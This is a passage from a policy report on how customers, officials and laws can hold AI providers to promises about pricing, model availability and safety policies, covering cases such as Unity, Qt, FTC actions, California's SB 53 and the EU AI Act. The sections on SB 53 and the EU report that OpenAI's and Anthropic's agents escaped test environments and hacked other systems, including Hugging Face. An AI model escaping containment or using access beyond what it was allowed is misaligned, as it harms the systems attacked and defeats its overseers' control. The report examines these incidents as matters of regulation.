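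Forking works better for the software around a model. In December 2025 Anthropic gave a foundation under the Linux Foundation its Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to outside tools. Anthropic can no longer change the standard on its own to suit its products, and anyone may copy it. This makes an agent's connections to tools easier to move, but it doesn't help customers recover the agent's memory or records from a provider that won't export them.

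### Tying the terms to a version

Unity makes a game engine, the software developers use to build video games. A game can take years to make, and switching engines halfway through may mean redoing much of the work.

In January 2019 developers were angry about a change to Unity's terms that had put a company called Improbable in breach of them. Unity backed down and made new promises in *Updated Terms of Service and commitment to being an open platform* (Ante, 2019). Developers who stayed on the same yearly version could keep its terms and still receive bug fixes. Unity would also record every change to its terms on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so developers could see what had changed and when.

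*Unity followup* (2023) reports that Unity's terms of October 2022 included a version of the promise, but those of April 2023 did not. Unity also removed the GitHub record of its terms. According to Kerr (2023), in *Unity removed terms of service from Github because "views were so low"*, a representative later said Unity did this because few people had looked at the record. The terms stayed on Unity's website, but developers lost the easiest way to notice that a clause was missing.

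On 12 September 2023 Unity announced that it would charge developers up to 20 cents for each install of a game that had passed certain thresholds. The fee would start in January 2024 and apply to games already on sale. If a free game past those thresholds gained a million new players, its developer could owe $200,000 even if most of them never spent anything.

Developers protested, and some switched off Unity's advertising service in their games, which cost the company revenue. Ten days later, Unity limited the fee to games made with its next major version. It put the version clause back into its terms on 6 November and restored the GitHub record (Unity, 2023). Its new chief executive cancelled the fee for games altogether in September 2024 (Bromberg, 2024, *A message to our community*). According to a reply on Unity's forum, the fee never took effect.

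The original clause had done little to stop Unity, which could leave it out of its next terms. It may have given developers who had accepted the earlier terms a legal argument, but Unity retreated before anyone tested it. Customers had to organise to get the promise back, as they did with Dungeons & Dragons.

The restored clause also has limits. Developers must accept the newest terms when they move to a later named version, and the full text published by Unity (2023) makes them responsible for keeping records that prove which terms apply. Unity guaranteed official support for the 2022 version only until May 2025 for most paying customers and May 2026 for the largest. After those dates, a developer could keep the old terms but might have to go without fixes, much like VMware's customers with permanent licences.

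Unity also kept its freedom over subscription prices, telling developers that prices could rise at renewal even for those on old terms (Unity, 2024). The yearly price of its Pro plan rose from $2,200 to $2,310 in January 2026, according to 80 Level's *Unity Announces Its Upcoming 2026 Price Changes*. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity risks fresh backlash with new fee demands* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Unity had emailed large studios to demand minimum payments of $250,000 to $2 million a year, depending on revenue. The terms Unity (2026) published in June rule out an installation fee for Unity 6 and earlier versions, but confirm that minimum spending may apply to its largest customers. Unity has so far kept its promise about the fee but has found other ways to charge more.

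AI providers could likewise tie their terms to each model, as Amazon did when it shortened its notice period only for new models. Anthropic's cut to 60 days' notice would have done much less harm if it had applied only to new models.

However, a game developer runs Unity's engine on its own computers, while an AI customer sends requests to the provider's computers. A guarantee that lasts as long as the model protects the customer little if the provider can retire the model in 60 days. The provider would also have to promise a minimum lifetime, as Amazon did when it promised 12 months for its older models.

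### Contracts, escrow and audits

A negotiated contract can fix the price, how long a model stays available and how reliably the service must work. Unlike a published policy, it normally can't change unless both sides agree. A customer whose contract promised six months' notice before GPT-4.1 was shut down could demand either that notice or compensation.

Compensation may be small, though, because software companies usually cap what a customer can recover. Unity's general terms (2026), for example, set the cap at $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is higher, and AI companies' standard terms often contain similar caps. If a customer pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million when its provider withdraws a service early, such a cap limits its recovery to $50,000. If the early withdrawal saves the provider $80,000, the provider still gains $30,000 after paying the customer.

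Federal agencies will pay half of OpenAI's usual price per token until the end of 2028, but the usual price could still rise. A contract that fixes the price also has to define the quality. The customer and provider could agree in advance on a set of test questions, and the customer could leave without penalty if the model's scores fell below a certain level. Such a clause would have helped anyone affected by Fable 5's hidden limits if the tests had included the kind of work Anthropic restricted.

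Escrow protects customers by having a supplier deposit its source code with a third party, which gives it to them if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier going bankrupt or abandoning the product. A similar arrangement has protected Qt, a set of tools for building programs' windows and menus, since 1998. The volunteers behind KDE, a free desktop for Linux, depended on Qt and worried that its owner might stop offering a free version. The owner agreed that if it did, a joint foundation could release Qt under a very permissive licence, which would let competitors sell it in their own products.

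That agreement has survived Qt's sale to Nokia in 2008 and to Digia in 2012. In 2020 a KDE representative reported that Qt's owner was considering giving paying customers new versions a year before everyone else. The company then said publicly that it remained committed to open source, and it kept releasing free versions. From 2021 it did restrict some long-term maintenance updates to paying customers, which the agreement allowed as long as the company published them within a year. The threat seems to have worked without anyone carrying it out.

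No leading developer of closed models appears to offer customers anything like this. A model's weights would be useful only to a customer that could also get the chips and software to run them. Depositing the weights with an outside company would also create another target for thieves, making it harder for developers to keep their promises to guard them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so it could bring an old model back, but customers have no right to demand this.

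Outside auditors can check promises that customers can't. If they had been able to test Anthropic's live system, they might have noticed the gap in its biology filters much sooner. But when an audit is voluntary, the company decides what the auditors see. METR could publicly disagree with part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, but it couldn't make the company change anything. Legally required audits can go further.

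### Giving outsiders a say in who runs the company

These arrangements mainly protect people who have a contract or a copy of something. Anthropic also has a body that is supposed to look after everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose and remove some of its directors. The share of directors they choose was meant to grow, and Anthropic says their appointees became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

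The trustees hold a special class of stock that gives them these powers and advance notice of certain major decisions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that, unlike most trusts, this one serves a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's mission.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is hard for outsiders to enforce. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that Anthropic and certain groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce this one, and that a large enough majority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' agreement. Investors who stood to lose money from a decision in the public interest could therefore, in principle, take away the trustees' power to make it.

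In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and there is no public evidence that the Trust tried to prevent this. The trustees may have agreed with the change. Their job is to decide what serves the mission, and that doesn't commit them to preserving any particular promise. The Trust may matter most in decisions that haven't arisen yet, such as whether to release a model that most of the company's investors want to sell but its safety staff don't.

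OpenAI's experience suggests that formal power may not be enough. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him but couldn't keep him out, because the people the company depended on disagreed and had somewhere else to go.

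### Which arrangements have the best record

The table ranks the arrangements by how well they have protected people when an owner wanted to change its terms. The order in the middle is uncertain because the cases are all famous and some rankings are based on a single example.

| Arrangement | Main case | Result | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | Dungeons & Dragons rules, 2023 | Owner can't withdraw them | Customers |
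| Release if the owner stops | Qt, since 1998 | Survived two sales | Customers |
| Freedom to fork | Elasticsearch, Terraform, Redis | Alternatives within months, two owners partly relented | Customers |
| Second supplier | Intel and AMD, 1982 | Worked until the 386 | Customers |
| Negotiated contract | AT&T and VMware, 2024 | Secret settlement | Large customers |
| Terms tied to a version | Unity, 2019 | Removed, then restored after protests | Customers |
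| Voluntary outside audit | METR and Anthropic, 2026 | Revealed a disagreement | Customers and the public |
| Independent trustees | Anthropic, since 2023 | No known reversal prevented | The public |

The arrangements near the top work even if the owner's managers change their minds or sell the company. Those near the bottom work only if somebody inside or close to the company objects and is listened to. The arrangements that could protect the public are at the bottom, because people can't protect themselves from a broken promise to test for biological weapons by forking software or switching suppliers.

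Publishing a model gives customers the strongest protection, but it can endanger the public. If researchers discover that a published model can help someone make a weapon, the developer cannot withdraw it. A promise to keep a closed model running for five years whatever happened would create a similar danger.

Wizards gave up some reasonable aims when it made its rules irrevocable. It had wanted to be able to act against hateful products that used its material (D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL ‘Playtest’*) and to keep the game out of schemes selling digital tokens (D&D Beyond's *An Update on the Open Game License (OGL)*). Publishers didn't trust it to use that power only for those purposes because they had just seen it try to collect royalties.

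AI providers could avoid part of this problem by keeping the right to withdraw a dangerous model but agreeing to pay if they misuse that right. For example, a contract could let the provider suspend a model immediately for safety reasons but require an independent expert to confirm the danger within a month. If the expert disagreed, the provider would refund three months of fees. A provider that only wanted its chips back would then gain little by claiming a safety problem. But the refund would have to be small enough that a provider with a real but uncertain worry would still suspend the model.

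## When does the law make a provider keep its promise?

Private arrangements bind only the companies that accept them, and most protect only customers. A law can bind a provider that never agreed to it, and public officials can act for people who have no contract with the provider. But no general rule makes a company keep every public promise. Consumer law covers promises that mislead people, competition authorities can turn a promise into a legal duty, and several new laws make AI developers follow their own safety policies.

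### When a broken promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh.

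The FTC (2004) said in its complaint that Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading course, had violated both rules. The policy on Gateway's website, quoted in the complaint, promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information. It also promised to notify customers of any material change and let them opt out. In April 2003 Gateway began renting out names, addresses, phone numbers and the age ranges and gender of customers' children. On 20 June it rewrote the policy to allow this, without drawing attention to the change, and applied the new wording to data it already held.

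The FTC brought three charges against Gateway. The first two were that it deceived customers by renting out their data while promising not to, and by failing to give the notice it had promised. The third, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004), was that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. The third charge matters most for AI providers because it can apply even if a company follows whatever policy is in force at the time.

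Gateway settled without admitting guilt. It paid $4,608, its profit from renting out the data, and for 20 years it had to get customers' active consent before applying a material change to data it had already collected. An FTC official told ClickZ, "You can change the rules, but not after the game has been played." The settlement bound only Gateway, but the FTC relied on the same principle when it warned WhatsApp and Facebook in 2014.

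A federal appeals court has accepted a similar argument about prices. The pest-control company Orkin had sold lifetime guarantees with an annual renewal fee that was not supposed to rise. In 1980 it raised the fee for more than 200,000 of these customers, which brought in over $7 million. The court ruled in 1988 that the increase was unfair and that the FTC didn't have to show that Orkin had deceived anyone.

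In early 2024 the FTC applied these ideas to AI in two blog posts. In the first, it warned companies that sell access to models that they could break the law by secretly training on customers' data after promising not to, and that it could make them delete the resulting models. In the second, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), it said that a company might act unfairly or deceptively if it announced looser data practices only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024).

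Blog posts create no legal duties, and the FTC has since become more reluctant to burden AI companies. In 2025 it removed several other posts about AI from the same period and set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. But Section 5 hasn't changed, and *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports from autumn 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

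The FTC's main weakness is that a company may pay little for a first violation. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to make companies repay what they gained. It usually obtains an order about future conduct, and large fines follow only if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws, and some let consumers sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its own law on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

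Of AI providers' changes to their data promises, OpenAI's advertising is the most similar to Gateway's conduct, because OpenAI apparently selects ads using chats that predate its advertising. The FTC would still have to prove that OpenAI had led users to expect otherwise, or that users suffered a substantial injury they couldn't avoid. Users can turn personalisation off, which would help OpenAI's defence. Anthropic largely avoided the problem in 2025 by excluding dormant chats from training.

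Consumer law is less help to a developer who lost money because OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 instead of six. The developer would probably have to argue either that the notice period was part of its contract, or that it had reasonably relied on a clear promise and letting OpenAI break that promise would be unjust. Even if the developer won, a cap on damages in OpenAI's terms might leave it with little.

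### Turning a promise into a legal duty

The European Commission suspected Microsoft of abusing its market position by tying its Internet Explorer browser to Windows. Microsoft offered to show European users a screen from which they could choose among rival browsers. In December 2009, the Commission made this offer legally binding until 2014, so Microsoft could not revise it on its own. In return, the Commission closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had broken the law.

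The choice screen worked well at first. Users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). But an update to Windows 7 left the screen out from May 2011 until July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error and took full responsibility, according to a statement quoted in MSPoweruser's *European Commission Imposes €561 Million Fine On Microsoft For Technical Error*.

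The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each user who wasn't shown the screen. Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013) notes that this was the first fine for breaking a commitment of this kind. The Commission only had to show that Microsoft had made a binding commitment and not kept it. It didn't have to prove that tying the browser to Windows had been illegal, that Microsoft had acted deliberately or that any rival had lost sales. The fine could have reached 10 percent of Microsoft's annual turnover, but Microsoft reduced it partly by cooperating with the investigation.

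Monitoring was much weaker than the penalty. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports that it was complying, and the failure lasted 14 months. A large fine deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice the violation. Suppose a company could gain €50 million by breaking a commitment and would be fined €561 million if caught. With a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be about €28 million, so the company would still profit on average. With a 50 percent chance, the expected fine would be about €280 million, far more than the gain.

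Patent promises are better monitored because the companies that depend on them can go to court themselves. Technical standards allow phones, routers and games consoles from different makers to work together. The owner of a patent that is essential to a standard usually promises the standards body to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that promise, the owner could demand excessive fees from manufacturers that had already built products around the standard.

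In 2010 Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of products that used its video and wireless patents, including the Xbox. Microsoft put the cost at more than $4 billion a year. A federal judge in Seattle ruled that Motorola's promises to two standards bodies were contracts that Microsoft could enforce, although it hadn't signed them. He set royalties that came to about $1.8 million a year. A jury awarded Microsoft $14.5 million in damages for Motorola's breach, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

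The FTC has held a company to a similar promise made by an earlier owner of its patents. In 1994 the chipmaker National Semiconductor offered to license a networking technology to anyone for a single payment of $1,000 if the technology became part of a standard. It did, but a later owner of the patents, Negotiated Data Solutions, demanded much more. In 2008 the FTC treated that demand as unlawful, although National's offer had been sincere, and Negotiated Data Solutions agreed to honour the old price. Two of the five commissioners dissented, so the legal theory was contested. Still, the outcome was better for users than at Twitter, where a new owner abandoned a ten-year-old promise to app developers.

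The patent cases don't apply easily to AI safety pledges. Patent owners gave their promises in return for a place in the standard, which is part of why the court could treat them as contracts. The White House and Seoul texts don't specify what the companies receive in return. An access promise would be easier to enforce as a contract if a provider made it to an industry body in exchange for something, such as a place on a list of approved suppliers.

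### California's law and the policies companies write themselves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. These duties cover companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies that meet only the computing threshold have less strict duties. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

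Only California's attorney general can sue. He can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its framework, publish a required document or report an incident. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

An exception protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not conduct that violates the framework. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). In a case like that, a court might excuse what the company said about its compliance and still find that it hadn't complied.

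The law's biggest gap is that a company can rewrite the policy it has to follow. A company that promises in its framework to pause when a model reaches a certain threshold violates the law if it doesn't. But if it removes that promise the day before, it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't set a standard for the justification or give anyone the power to reject it. Outsiders could also be reading an outdated version for up to a month.

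In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 was in force but didn't prevent the change, and Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons straight away. The law is more useful against quiet changes and missing documents. If OpenAI again stopped requiring tests for some fine-tuned models, it would have to justify the change if it was material, instead of leaving readers to find it. Google would probably violate the law if it again released its best model three weeks before the safety report. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would struggle to describe a public release that way.

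Employees may see violations that outsiders can't. SB 53 forbids companies from retaliating against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks who report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Lawmakers originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Several violations could bring a larger total fine, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation, but the fine alone would rarely outweigh the benefit of releasing a major model early.

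### The hack that California's law didn't cover

The first major test came when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that the agents did no serious damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting.

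The law's definitions help explain why. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Incidents that cause catastrophic harm also count, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm, so a near miss can fall outside them even if it reveals a serious weakness.

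OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

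California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) says the suit blames this lack of safeguards for the hack. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so developers can still be sued over incidents they don't have to report under it. The case may show whether a court will treat a company's statements about safety as promises to the public.

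### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the rule that companies must keep the commitments they choose for themselves. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, explain that an earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's. But the final version creates a state office that can add transparency requirements, so New York could require companies to publish more about changes to their frameworks without passing another law.

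| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Can the company weaken its own policy? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes | Yes, but it must still limit serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
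| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's new law requires outside evaluations, which California and New York both considered and dropped, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under such a law, a company can still choose weak commitments, but it will find it harder to claim falsely that it is keeping them.

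Supporters of these state laws argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes this fast. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports letting companies design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. That requires a government able to check them, and Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor RAISE explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

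The EU relies less on companies' voluntary promises. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. Following a code of practice is one way to show they comply. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

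This comes closer than the American state laws to a binding promise to pause. A signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and can revise them, but the Commission can challenge whether they satisfy the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with annual turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion. Businesses that build a provider's model into their own AI systems can't sue under these rules, but they can file a complaint with the Commission.

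The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's much larger fines would not apply to the kind of incident that led California to sue.

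### Making it easier to leave

A law that makes switching easier can help customers even if their provider promised them nothing. The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 to "data processing services", which include cloud storage, computing and software used over the internet. Providers can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and they normally have 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, they can't charge for switching.

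The Act's definition seems broad enough to cover many of the AI models that providers run for customers in the cloud, though it doesn't mention AI models. Customers can export the data they put into a service and the data generated by their use of it. For an AI agent, this should include instructions, files and at least part of the record of its work. Providers don't have to hand over their trade secrets or intellectual property, so a customer probably couldn't export a fine-tuned version of a closed model.

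National authorities enforce these rules, and customers can also rely on the switching rights their contracts must contain. Customers would have to show that the service is covered and that the provider obstructed the move, but not that it broke a promise. The law still allows fixed-term contracts with proportionate penalties for leaving early, so it may not free a company that has agreed to a minimum spend. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rules for some custom-made services and for smaller providers, but only under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, before most AI agents existed.

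Competition law can also keep a route to customers open. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business API starting on 15 January 2026. The ban didn't apply to its own assistant, Meta AI. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had been using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend its ban on rival chatbots while the authority investigated. In February 2026, the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. In March, Meta said it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

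The authorities didn't need to find a broken promise, but for a final decision they would have to prove that Meta had abused a dominant position. For a temporary order, the Commission needs initial evidence of such abuse and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The rule would probably not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude, because Windsurf could buy similar models elsewhere and Anthropic would be hard to describe as dominant.

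### What officials obtained from OpenAI

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since it was founded, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware have unique powers over nonprofits, as WHYY reported in *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. When OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed both officials to raise no objection, and part of a large investment from SoftBank depended on the result. That September, in a letter quoted by MLex, they told OpenAI's board that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices".

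OpenAI signed an agreement with California on 27 October, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection with similar conditions. The California agreement (California Attorney General, 2025) keeps the nonprofit in control of the new for-profit company, with the power to appoint and remove its directors. When these directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all board meetings.

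OpenAI must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. It must also notify him in advance of material changes to the safety committee's authority. He can hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to examine the changes that require 21 days' notice. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

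These conditions are stronger than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in one respect, because an official outside the company can go to court over them. But the attorney general receives notice of changes without a veto over them, and might have to use his wider powers over charities to block one. The agreement also allows the safety committee to stop a release but doesn't require it to in any particular case. The California Attorney General's office said publicly that the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", which goes further than the agreement's terms.

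The agreement covers neither the 20 percent of computing power OpenAI promised to safety research nor GPT-4o, so it would not have saved either. It mainly protects the people who can overrule OpenAI's commercial managers. Officials could obtain it only because OpenAI needed something from them, which won't happen often. The European Commission had a similar opportunity when it reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, but it cleared the deal without making Facebook's assurances about user data binding.

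### Which promises these laws would have protected

| Promise or change | Who could act | What they would have to prove | Likely protection today |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six months' notice for GPT-4.1 | Developers who lost money | A binding promise or reasonable reliance, and a loss | Some compensation at best |
| OpenAI using old chats to choose ads | FTC or a state | That OpenAI misled users, or caused substantial harm they couldn't avoid | Uncertain |
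| Anthropic's pause | European Commission | That a model's serious risks weren't properly controlled | Against a dangerous release, but not against the change of policy |
| Google's prompt safety reports | California's attorney general | That Google released a covered model without a report | Good, though the fine is small |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Attorneys general | That OpenAI broke its agreement | Good |
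| Amazon's six months' notice for new models | Nobody, in most cases | | None, because Amazon changed it openly and only for new models |

The new AI laws give little special protection to promises about prices and notice, even though these are the easiest for customers to check. Legislators have concentrated on catastrophic risks and left most business customers to negotiate their own contracts, which small developers can rarely do.

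SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would have given a developer in Anthropic's position a weak defence against the Pentagon. The Trump administration wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a lighter national framework, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. A federal plan from June 2026 lets companies choose whether to give the government early access to their models.

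Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models act against third parties in ways the developers didn't intend. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards for developers.

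Any of the three bills could protect the public even if a company withdrew its own promises, because the power to block a model wouldn't depend on those promises. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.
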